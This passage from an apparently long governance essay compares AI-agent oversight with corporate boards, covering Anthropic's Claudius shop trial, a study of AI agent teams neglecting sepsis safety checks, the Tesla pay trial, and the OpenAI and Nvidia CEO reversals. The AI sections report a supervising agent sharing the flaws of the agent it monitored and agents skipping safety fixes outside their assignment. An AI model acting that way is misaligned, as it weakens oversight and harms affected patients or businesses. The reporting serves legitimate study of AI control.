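In the next phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and appointed a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. Cash was supposed to press Claudius to perform and stop it from giving so much away. Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back. Cash announced that it must approve all financial decisions and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%.

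Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue. Suppose an item costs the shop $12 and sells for $20. A 20% discount still leaves a $4 profit, while a full refund to a customer who keeps the item leaves a $12 loss. This looks like the problem of the builder with a bonus for punctuality, where pressure to improve one measure causes losses elsewhere, though refunds may have risen for other reasons.

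Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but granted about eight times as many. On a human board, that record might suggest that the supervisor was afraid of losing a seat or a friend, but Cash had neither to lose. Anthropic thinks Cash was lenient because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, including an eagerness to please that probably came from training them to be helpful. Cash is a good example of a problem Kolt had warned about, that AI monitors might share the flaws of the agents they watch.

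The two also shared gaps in their knowledge. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. At night, they sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of running the shop.

The business improved, and weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash. It gives more credit to a rule that Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and to tools such as an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It also thinks a third agent, which designed and sold clothing, helped because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. The inventory list addressed competence, since Claudius needed to know what items had cost to protect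 its profit margin. Cash's targets, which worked more like incentives, did less good.

These are judgements rather than measurements, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and supervision over the same months and had no second shop for comparison. The staff also eventually grew tired of pestering Claudius for deals. The trial is still good evidence that an added supervisor may not supervise effectively. A human who knew about onions, or a different model, might have caught more mistakes.

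### Teams that leave checking to someone else

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared AI agents working alone with the same models working in teams. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a patient with untreated sepsis would die. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

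No program could both catch 95% of the sepsis cases and stay within the budget. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 and would miss at least half of the cases. The experiment therefore measured how the agents chose between safety and cost, not whether they could find a perfect answer.

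In the standard team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The team's program usually caught fewer cases than a single agent's program did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and 1 to 36 points for the others. Lack of ability does not explain the team's failure, because the same model did much better alone.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. An agent that had written one part of the program tended to stay within its assignment, even when it saw a problem it would have fixed if working alone. The table shows how much various arrangements improved on the standard team, averaged across models, and how much of that improvement remained after adjusting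 statistically for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Extra cases after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 12 |

One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and authorized to change any part of it. Most of the benefit came from more checking and repair. The written specification hardly changed how much the agents checked, but it seems to have made each of them more cautious. The lead alone worked unevenly on two of the models, and combining the lead with the specification was the most reliable.

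Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, and neither did requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. The group chat helped some models, but its average effect could be due to chance.

Results on other tasks were less clear. When the agents built a program to recommend news articles, teams let through more misinformation than single agents did, but the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points. A lack of checking also explained less of the difference. In a consulting-proposal task, adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command made one model's team score better than a single agent. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may behave differently.

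Large boards may have a similar problem for a different reason. In the free-riding model, directors leave work to others to save themselves effort. The AI agents gained no leisure by doing less and had no financial stake in the outcome. They checked less because checking was not part of their assignment. Paying directors in shares could reduce free-riding, but it would not help if each director believed that a task such as overseeing food safety was somebody else's job.

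Making one director responsible for a particular risk could help with both problems, because that director could no longer assume a colleague was handling it, and the others would know whom to blame. Boards already do something similar through committees, as Boeing's did for aircraft safety, but a committee's members may still leave the work to each other. The AI safety lead could also inspect and repair the program directly, while a director normally has to ask the chief executive for information and persuade the rest of the board to act.

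## Trial evidence on a pay negotiation: Tesla and Elon Musk

Boards usually negotiate a chief executive's pay in private, but a lawsuit exposed the negotiations at the electric-car maker Tesla. In 2018, Tesla gave its chief executive, Elon Musk, the largest pay award ever made by a listed company, and the shareholder Richard Tornetta sued Musk and the directors. At a five-day trial in November 2022, directors, executives and pay consultants testified about how they had reached the terms, and lawyers checked their answers against emails and drafts. The judge set out the evidence in *Tornetta v. Musk* (McCormick, 2024).

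### The 2018 award

The award consisted of twelve blocks of options, each covering 1% of Tesla's shares. The first block required Tesla's market value, then less than $60 billion, to reach $100 billion, and each further block required another $50 billion, up to $650 billion. For each block, Tesla also had to meet one of sixteen targets for revenue or for a measure of profit. Musk could buy the shares at $350.02, the market price when the board approved the award, and then had to hold them for five years.

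If Tesla met enough targets for every block to vest, the award would be worth up to $55.8 billion. Tesla's valuer put the chance of reaching the first market-value target at about 46%, and each of the last seven at less than 10%. Allowing for these odds, Tesla valued the award at $2.6 billion. That was still about 250 times the median for chief executives of similar companies and 33 times Musk's previous award, from 2012.

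### How the board negotiated

The four outside directors on Tesla's compensation committee were responsible for negotiating with Musk. Their chair, Ira Ehrenpreis, spoke to Musk by phone on April 9, 2017, and Musk proposed an award of 1% of the shares for each extra $50 billion of market value. Neither took notes. The only record of what they said is in drafts of the document that Tesla later sent to shareholders, and the final version does not mention the call.

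| Date | Who proposed it | Size, as a share of Tesla's existing shares | Market value needed for the full award |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2017 | Musk | 15% | About $800 billion |
| November 9, 2017 | Musk | About 17% | $550 billion |
| December 1, 2017 | Musk | About 12% | $550 billion |
| December 10, 2017 | Committee | 12% | $650 billion |

Musk meant his November proposal to lower his pay request. He asked for 10% of a larger total, which included shares Tesla might have to issue later, and Tesla's staff calculated that this came to more than his original request. He then lowered the request, which he described at trial as "me negotiating against myself".

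The defendants presented the committee's last change as a concession, because Musk had to add another $100 billion of market value for the same percentage. McCormick found no evidence that anyone had bargained for it. The directors preferred to count only existing shares because it was simpler, and Musk's request came to about 12% on that basis. At 1% per block, the award then had twelve blocks instead of ten, which raised the final target.

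The five-year holding period had a similar history. Shares that the owner cannot sell are worth less, so a holding period reduces the value a company has to report. Ehrenpreis had asked the advisers for "creative options" to get a bigger discount on the reported value, and McCormick found no other explanation in the documents for choosing five years. Musk testified that the board had pushed for the holding period and that it was his biggest concern, but no document showed him resisting it.

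Musk also controlled the pace. An early schedule gave the committee less than three weeks and only one meeting to approve an award it had not yet discussed. A pay consultant asked for more time, and Ehrenpreis refused. Musk later slowed the work, paused it and restarted it. He changed the timetable or the terms shortly before six of the ten meetings at which directors discussed the award, which made it hard for them to prepare.

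The committee never commissioned a benchmarking study, which compares a proposed award with pay at similar companies. Its consultant testified that the award was too far from normal pay for a comparison to be useful. McCormick thought the award's unusual size made a comparison more important. Boards can bias such comparisons through their choice of companies, but almost any choice would have shown the directors how unusual this award was.

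### The directors' ties to Musk

Two of the four committee members had close ties to Musk. Antonio Gracias had done business with him for about twenty years, and their families took holidays together. Gracias's Tesla shares were worth about $1 billion by 2021, and he had invested in several of Musk's other companies. Ehrenpreis had known Musk for more than fifteen years, had at least $75 million invested in Musk's companies other than Tesla, and said the relationship had significantly influenced his career.

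The other two members, Robyn Denholm and Brad Buss, were not friends of Musk, but their pay as Tesla directors had made up much of their wealth. Denholm later made $280 million by selling some of the options she had received as a director, and called the money "life-changing". Being paid in shares gave both directors more to lose by challenging Musk, though such pay may also make directors more diligent. The committee made attendance at its working group's meetings optional for Denholm and Buss, so the two members closest to Musk did most of the work.

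The directors also relied on managers who worked for Musk. Todd Maron, Tesla's general counsel and previously Musk's divorce lawyer, reported to Musk and carried proposals between him and the committee. Maron called the process "cooperative" and saw no conflict between the two sides. Ehrenpreis testified, "We were not on different sides of things."

Gracias explained this approach by saying that executives need to feel fairly treated. He said nobody on the committee negotiated by naming a number and arguing over it. The argument for friendly boards is that they can get information from the executive, but that is a weak reason to go easy on the executive's pay, where the two sides' interests conflict.

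### Entire fairness

Courts usually review pay decisions under the business judgment rule. But if the other party to the deal controls the company, directors may be unable to refuse, so the defendants must prove that the deal was entirely fair. The judge considers fair dealing (the deal's timing, the negotiations, and how directors and shareholders approved it) together with fair price (its economic terms).

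Musk owned 21.9% of Tesla, so he could not outvote the other shareholders. McCormick still found that he had controlled this transaction. He was chief executive, chairman and the company's public face, half the directors then active were either Musk or not independent of him, and the committee had behaved as though it worked for him.

Tesla had made the award conditional on a vote of shareholders other than Musk and his brother, and 73% of the votes cast were in favour. An informed vote would have moved the burden of proof to Tornetta. But Tesla had told shareholders that the committee members were independent, and had not mentioned the April phone call, so McCormick left the burden with the defendants.

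McCormick concluded that the defendants had not met their burden of proving the award fair, and she ordered Tesla to cancel it. She did not calculate what a fair award would have been. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's later *Opinion Awarding Attorney's Fees and Denying Motion to Revise the Post-Trial Opinion* (2024), she wrote that she had not found that Musk should have been paid nothing, and that the board could have chosen from a range of healthy amounts.

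### Whether Tesla needed to make the award

Musk already had a strong incentive to increase Tesla's value. He owned 21.9% of the shares, so he would gain about $11 billion from each $50 billion increase. If Tesla issued no new shares, growth of $600 billion would have earned him about $131 billion without the award. The award could add another $55.8 billion, or about 40% more.

One of the consultants' presentations included the question of whether Musk needed extra pay, given what he owned. McCormick found no evidence that any director had discussed it. Musk testified that he would have stayed even if shareholders had rejected the award, and in May 2017 he had said publicly that he intended to be involved with Tesla for the rest of his life.

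Musk also ran the rocket company SpaceX and had several other businesses, and the directors said they wanted to keep his attention on Tesla. But the award did not require him to spend any minimum amount of time there. The committee planned to raise the subject with him in September 2017 but did not. Musk said at trial that such a condition would have been "silly", and Maron thought that asking for one would have meant losing him.

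Maron may have been right, in which case the board had little bargaining power. A board that believes nobody can replace its chief executive will find it hard to refuse his requests, even if every director is independent. Still, Tesla's directors never found out what Musk would have accepted, though they could have asked for a commitment or offered half as much without threatening to dismiss him.

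### The case for the award

The defendants also had a good argument, which they summed up as "6% for $600 billion". The award would raise Musk's stake by about six percentage points in return for $600 billion of growth in Tesla's market value. He would receive nothing unless that value rose by more than two-thirds. When the board was designing the award, Tesla was struggling to mass-produce its Model 3, and many investors were betting that the company would fail. By the end of 2021 its market value was more than $1 trillion, and by January 2023 every block of the award had vested.

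Shareholders might accept this because the maximum award was about 9% of the $600 billion. If the award produced more than 9% of the growth, they were better off with it than with no award. That seems quite possible for a company so dependent on one person. However, a smaller award might have produced the same growth, and there is no way to test that. McCormick found that the defendants had not proved that the award caused Musk's efforts or that those efforts alone caused the growth.

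The difficulty of the targets is also disputed. Tesla told shareholders that they were very difficult, but its internal forecasts in December 2017 implied that it would meet eleven of the sixteen operating targets by 2020. Soon after the vote, Tesla disclosed that it considered three of the operating targets more than 70% likely to be met within about a year. The defendants replied that Musk used the forecasts to motivate staff and that Tesla often missed them. Tesla's results from 2018 to 2020 did fall short of a later, more cautious forecast. The market-value targets were probably harder to meet than the operating targets.

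After McCormick cancelled the award, Tesla asked shareholders to approve it again and sent them her full opinion. In June 2024 a majority of the disinterested shares voted for it. McCormick refused to change her decision. She ruled that the defendants could not create new evidence after losing a trial, that they had raised the vote as a defence too late, and that a shareholder vote alone could not approve a deal with a controlling shareholder. She also found that Tesla had misled shareholders about the vote's effect.

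The second vote is good evidence that most shareholders were willing to pay Musk what the board had promised, even after reading about the board's failings. It is weaker evidence of whether the board needed to promise so much in 2018. By 2024 Musk had already done the work, and Tesla had warned that a replacement award could bring an accounting charge of more than $25 billion.

### The appeal

On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored the award. The court held in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) that cancelling a deal is a proper remedy only if a court can return both sides to where they started. Musk had worked for six years to meet the targets, and no court could give him that time back. McCormick had pointed out that Musk's existing shares had earned him tens of billions of dollars, but the Supreme Court replied that those gains were not what Tesla had promised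 him for this work.

The justices also held that Tornetta, not the defendants, had to propose a workable alternative. He had originally asked the court, as an alternative, to bring the award into line with pay at comparable companies, but had dropped that request. With no other remedy available, the justices awarded $1 in damages. They also replaced the $345 million that McCormick had awarded Tornetta's lawyers with four times their ordinary fees, a total the defendants had put at $54.5 million.

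The justices had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors had breached their duties, so they decided only the remedy and neither endorsed nor rejected McCormick's findings about control and fairness. Those findings remain the most detailed account of the negotiations, but they lack the authority of findings upheld on appeal.

### Texas and a larger award

Hours after McCormick's first decision, Musk announced that Tesla would hold a vote on moving its state of incorporation from Delaware to Texas. The board asked a committee of two directors to consider the move. One stepped down over possible doubts about his independence, and the other, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, recommended both the move and the second vote on Musk's pay. Shareholders approved the move in June 2024, so Texas law now governs the duties of Tesla's directors.

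In November 2025, before the appeal was decided, shareholders approved a new award worth up to $1 trillion. IANS's *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk board seat* (2026) puts the award at about 423.7 million shares, again split into twelve blocks that depend on market value and operating targets. The shares would have to trade at about $2,360 each to be worth $1 trillion. Tesla valued the award at $158 billion for accounting purposes. In May 2026, it reported that Musk had not yet earned any of the blocks.

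At Tesla's next annual meeting, on December 3, 2026, shareholders approved the previous year's executive pay in an advisory vote and re-elected Musk and Denholm to the board, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *特斯拉股东批准2025年高管薪酬咨询性议案* (2026). Denholm, who now chairs the board, also leads a committee negotiating a possible merger with SpaceX. This is a harder version of her task in 2017 because Musk is on both sides of the deal. She told the meeting that the companies had not reached an agreement.

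A merger would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares (EconoTimes, *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled*, 2026). Small investors often don't vote, which makes that threshold harder to reach. In September 2026 American regulators cleared a Tesla programme that automatically votes small investors' shares with the board (Lambert, *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*, 2026). These votes may show trust in the board, but they are poor evidence of what shareholders think of a particular deal.

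### Delaware changes its rules

Delaware's legislature changed the law in 2025, while the Tesla appeal was pending. Price Benowitz's *A New Corporate Conflict-of-Interest Law Gets Its First Court Test*, a law firm's summary, explains that the statute defines a controlling shareholder for the first time. A shareholder without a majority of the votes or the right to elect most of the directors counts as controlling only with at least a third of the votes and power over management. Musk's 21.9% would not have been enough. Tornetta could still have argued that too many of the directors lacked independence, but the new law made that harder to show at listed companies.

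A Delaware judge first applied the new presumption of independence in June 2026, in a case about the insurer Fidelity National Financial. *Delaware court splits Foley pay fight at Fidelity National Financial* (Bongat, 2026) describes two claims by a shareholder, Patrick Ayers. One concerned a $50 million share grant to the company's founder and chairman, William Foley. A special committee had hired a pay consultant, asked for legal advice and bargained Foley down from $60 million. The judge dismissed this claim because Ayers had not shown that most of the board was unable to decide fairly whether to sue.

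Ayers had argued that three directors were too close to Foley because they sat on the boards of his other companies and had invested with him in sports teams, but the judge did not consider this enough. McCormick had found that Gracias's business ties to Musk were enough on their own to compromise him. The two cases are hard to compare, because Gracias's ties were much larger and McCormick had the evidence from a full trial, while the Fidelity judge was deciding only whether Ayers's complaint could go ahead.

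Ayers's other claim, about the directors' own pay, survived. He alleged that their pay was 21% above the median at similar companies in 2022 and 67% above it in 2024, although Fidelity was behind those companies in revenue and profit. Delaware courts still require directors who set their own pay to prove that it is entirely fair, but shareholders now have less chance of getting a trial over what directors pay someone else.

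A committee that bargains, as Fidelity's did, is better than one that doesn't, but a lower final figure is weak evidence of hard bargaining. An executive who expects the committee to ask for a reduction can ask for more at the start. Musk's award also ended up smaller than his first request, but he made that reduction himself.

### What one extreme case can show

The Tesla trial cannot show how often boards negotiate this way. Few chief executives own a fifth of a large company or have such a following among investors, and shareholders are most likely to sue over awards that already look suspicious. The record also has gaps. Lawyers had edited the minutes, and by the time of the trial Ehrenpreis could not remember the phone call in which Musk proposed the terms.

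The case also does not fit any single theory of pay neatly. The award was public and depended on results, unlike the hidden pay that the managerial-power explanation predicts. However, the committee looked for ways to reduce the award's reported value, which is consistent with that explanation.

The Tesla case shows that a board can look independent on paper and still not bargain with its chief executive over pay. According to Tesla's public filings, a committee of four directors whom the company called independent had professional advisers and discussed the pay plan for months, the pay depended entirely on performance, and shareholders approved the plan with 73% of the votes. But emails and testimony at trial showed that Musk had proposed the basic terms more than two months before the committee first discussed them.

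## Two chief executives who left and returned: OpenAI in 2023 and Nvidia in 2026

Tesla's directors never found out what would have happened if they had refused Elon Musk's terms, but two other boards did part with a celebrated chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days. Nvidia's directors accepted Jensen Huang's resignation in November 2026, and he was back within two weeks.

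### OpenAI's dismissal of Altman

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had an unusual structure in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors had a duty to ensure that powerful AI benefits humanity, not to maximise profit. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and no shareholder could vote the directors out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had no direct stake in the company, so the board could not rely on share ownership to guide his decisions.

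The board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Their four votes would not have been a majority on the board of nine that existed before three directors left earlier that year.

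In *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023), the company said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision to remove him only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day, and the board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Two days later it replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider.

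On Monday, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return.

The employees had a financial reason to support Altman, as well as loyalty to him. Investors had been about to buy shares from them at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable, because they could have continued similar work together at a company with plenty of computing power. The directors had the legal right to keep Altman out, but doing so might have left OpenAI with almost no employees.

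The board won some concessions in return for reinstating Altman. He and Brockman came back without their board seats, and Altman agreed to an outside investigation. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

### What the directors said Altman had kept from them

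Toner gave a fuller explanation in a May 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show*. She said Altman had withheld information for years, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied to the board. According to Toner, the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

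These examples differ in seriousness. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, using a model from a series already available, and few people there expected it to become so popular. A chief executive might reasonably have thought it too minor to raise with the board. The company said that Altman owned the fund temporarily and had no financial interest in it, but directors responsible for monitoring conflicts of interest still need to know about such an arrangement. Inaccurate information about safety would be the most serious, since safety was central to the nonprofit's purpose.

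Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper she co-wrote that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. Toner said he then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. Altman later said, apparently about this dispute, that he had believed a director was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the matter with "more grace and care". In a January 2025 blog post, he called the whole episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included".

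The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI summarised the firm's conclusions in March 2024. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, and that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

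Both sides could claim some support from this. A board can dismiss a chief executive without misconduct serious enough to require it, and a director who cannot trust what the chief executive says has a good reason to want a replacement. However, OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot tell what the investigators concluded about each allegation. The directors who received it also owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back.

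In October 2025, Sutskever's testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed where some of the allegations had come from. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of the evidence came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked it with some of the other people involved. He had not shown Altman the memo because he feared that Altman would hide the problems.

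Economists doubt that subordinates often report on a chief executive to outside directors, but here two senior managers did, so the directors had better information than most part-time boards get. Much of it was second-hand, which gave them a reason to check it before acting.

Secrecy made the dismissal possible but harder to sustain. Toner said the directors gave no warning because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. WilmerHale criticised them for acting without conducting a full inquiry, notifying important stakeholders or letting Altman respond. Without that preparation, they had no explanation that might have persuaded employees and no successor the staff already supported. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

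### Nvidia's resignation and reversal

Nvidia makes most of the chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI. Huang co-founded it in 1993 and had led it ever since. According to Tangermann (2026), in *“Diva Down:” Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*, *The New York Times* reported in late October 2026 that Huang had had an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and in November that he had had another with an Nvidia executive. China has denied running an intelligence operation against Huang, and he disputes that the first woman was a Chinese asset.

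On November 8, Nvidia announced that independent directors would investigate the reported "foreign intelligence effort". The board said it had confidence in Huang and no reason to believe anyone had compromised the company's secrets. Huang apologised to employees the same day in Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company* and promised to cooperate. Two days later, Nvidia said, the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm.

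The board accepted Huang's resignation on November 11, according to a filing cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). Nvidia announced the resignation the next day, thanking him but giving no reason. It named the finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and made Harvey Jones the board's first chair. Because Huang is over 60, the usual method for classifying departures would have counted his as a retirement had there been no press reports of pressure.

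At the start of a call with investors on November 17, Jones said that Huang had resigned voluntarily after disclosing behaviour "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct standards and cultural norms", according to The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* (2026). Jones added that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, who had said hours earlier that he would be honoured to return. The board had already hired a search firm, and a campaign called "Stand With Jensen" was growing, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026).

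The following day, Jones told employees that the directors had acted over personal conduct and a "lack of candor", according to *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"*, an opinion article by Tian, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques (2026). On November 23, Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to bring Huang back as president, chief executive and director. It said the directors had met with him several times and were now satisfied with his candor and his ability to lead. Input from "senior levels of the United States government" had also made the board confident that he posed no national security risk.

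The government's input could have been useful, since intelligence agencies may know things about a suspected spy that no law firm can find out. But it came from an administration that wanted Huang back. *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump told CNBC he had joined a board meeting by phone to argue for the reinstatement. The input also addressed only one of the board's concerns and had no bearing on whether Huang had broken the code of conduct or misled the directors. The board gave its conclusion on those points but little explanation.

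The independent directors had not finished their investigation when the board voted, and it continues. Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia board shows “lack of backbone” in re-hiring Jensen Huang* that Nvidia also faced lawsuits from shareholders and inquiries by Congress, the FBI and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The company said it would continue to cooperate with the government's investigations.

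### Whether Nvidia's directors were right to give way

Investors wanted Huang back. Nolan (2026) reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's shares were up about 34% by midday on November 23, and that the S&P 500 had gained 5%. Kahn describes Nvidia as a $4 trillion company, which would make the rise in its shares worth about $1 trillion. That is more than 3,000 times Taylor's estimate of what it costs shareholders to replace the head of a typical large company.

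Even Jesse Fried, a longtime critic of chief executives' influence over boards, defended the decision. He told Kahn that a board's job is to create long-term value for shareholders, and that the market's response suggested this board had. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive search firm, thought Huang's absence was doing the company more harm than his return would.

The share price is good evidence that investors thought the company would be worth more with Huang in charge, but the $1 trillion reflects more than his talent. His return also ended an uncertain search and showed that the president supported the company while the government was tightening controls on chip exports. Without him, some of Nvidia's investments in its customers might have been at risk. Investors could have valued all of this even if they thought a successor would run the business just as well.

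Critics worried about what Huang would do next. Charles Elson, a governance expert, told Bomey that Huang had hidden the affair from the board and asked whether directors could trust what he said in future. The business ethicist Peter Jaworski, also speaking to Bomey, asked what constraints the board could still put on Huang. Sonnenfeld called for the whole board to resign.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about what to do after misconduct and the other about how to deter it. Suppose misconduct costs a company $10 billion and replacing the executive would cost $100 billion. Shareholders would like the executive to expect dismissal for misconduct, but once it has happened, they are better off keeping the executive. Dismissal would be worth the cost only if the board's resulting reputation prevented more than ten such episodes. If a well-prepared successor cut the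 cost of replacement to $5 billion, preventing one would be enough.

Nvidia's directors may therefore have made a reasonable choice in November after years of poor preparation. Linda Ford, who heads a professional body for governance specialists, told Kahn that the board had no succession plan before the crisis. Huang had as many as 60 people reporting directly to him, and the board had never had a chair. Even so, the directors were wrong to rule out his return so firmly if they were not prepared to accept the consequences. Reversing their position six days later probably made their next threat less credible than if they had said nothing.

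### What independence could not supply

Nvidia's board was very different from OpenAI's. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that two of Nvidia's directors were early investors who joined in 1993, and two others had been senior executives at a company whose first customer for chip-design software was Nvidia. The lead independent director came from Nvidia's longtime law firm. Nada Kakabadse, a professor of governance, told Huamani and Chan that directors stop being independent after about eight years, and five of Nvidia's ten directors had served longer than that.

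Every Nvidia director had joined under Huang, so by the measure of co-option described earlier, he had co-opted the entire board. Yet the directors accepted his resignation unanimously and at first refused to take him back. OpenAI's outside directors had no shares in the company and were willing to confront Altman, but they gave in and took him back even sooner. Independence can make directors more willing to act, but it does not help them run the company after the chief executive leaves.

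At OpenAI, the pressure to bring back the chief executive came from staff, who could leave together for Microsoft, much as Market Basket's employees had walked out in 2014. At Nvidia, Kress told investors that the leadership team had coped well, and the company had just reported that revenue had more than doubled in a year. The pressure there came mainly from investors, technology founders and President Trump, whose government controls Nvidia's access to foreign markets. Trump said his intervention was crucial, but the directors might have reversed their decision anyway, because the share price was falling and no successor was ready.

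The political scientist Daniel Kinderman told Huamani and Chan that the idea of an independent board loses its meaning if a president tells the board what to do. The models of dismissal, in which a board compares one executive with another, do not include this kind of pressure. A board that depends on a government's goodwill also has to consider whom the government prefers, even if that person would be worse for shareholders in every other way.

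Better explanations might have helped OpenAI's board, since its employees heard almost nothing about why it had acted. At Nvidia, Jones gave investors and staff a reason, but the campaign for Huang's return continued and the decision did not stand.

### New directors and new committees

OpenAI mainly changed the people on its board. In March 2024 it added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo as directors and returned Altman to the board. It also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business when OpenAI reorganised in 2025. The legal power to dismiss Altman therefore remained, but the directors most willing to use it had left.

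Nvidia kept its directors but changed how information would reach them. On November 17, it set up a committee of three directors to oversee national security and export controls. Staff in those areas would report directly to the committee as well as to the chief executive. After Huang's return, Nvidia also said that Jones would remain chair and that it would hire a chief compliance officer, who would report to the board's nominating and governance committee.

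These changes address a real weakness, because Nvidia's directors had apparently relied on Huang and the newspapers to learn about his conduct. A compliance officer who reports to a committee has less need to go through the person under suspicion. But better information about an executive helps little if acting on it would do the company too much harm. Preparing Kress or another internal candidate to take over would do more to restore the threat of dismissal, though Huang has little reason to help.

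### Dismissals that held

Both cases are famous because the executive came back, so they are a poor guide to how often boards give way. Tian mentions several dismissals that were not reversed, even at large, well-known companies. Boeing removed Harry Stonecipher in 2005 over an affair that broke its code of conduct, and Mark Hurd lost his job as HP's chief executive in 2010 because his expense reports had hidden his involvement with a contractor.

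Some dismissals attract little attention. One of the Israeli boards described earlier eased out its chief executive so quietly that the company announced the departure with thanks. A board that has prepared a successor and won over its senior managers may get no press coverage at all when it dismisses a chief executive. Including such cases would make the power to dismiss look stronger than it does here.

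The evidence about Nvidia is also only a few weeks old and comes mostly from company statements and news reports. Nobody has yet testified about what the directors discussed between November 17 and 23. At OpenAI, almost two years passed before Sutskever's memo came out in testimony.
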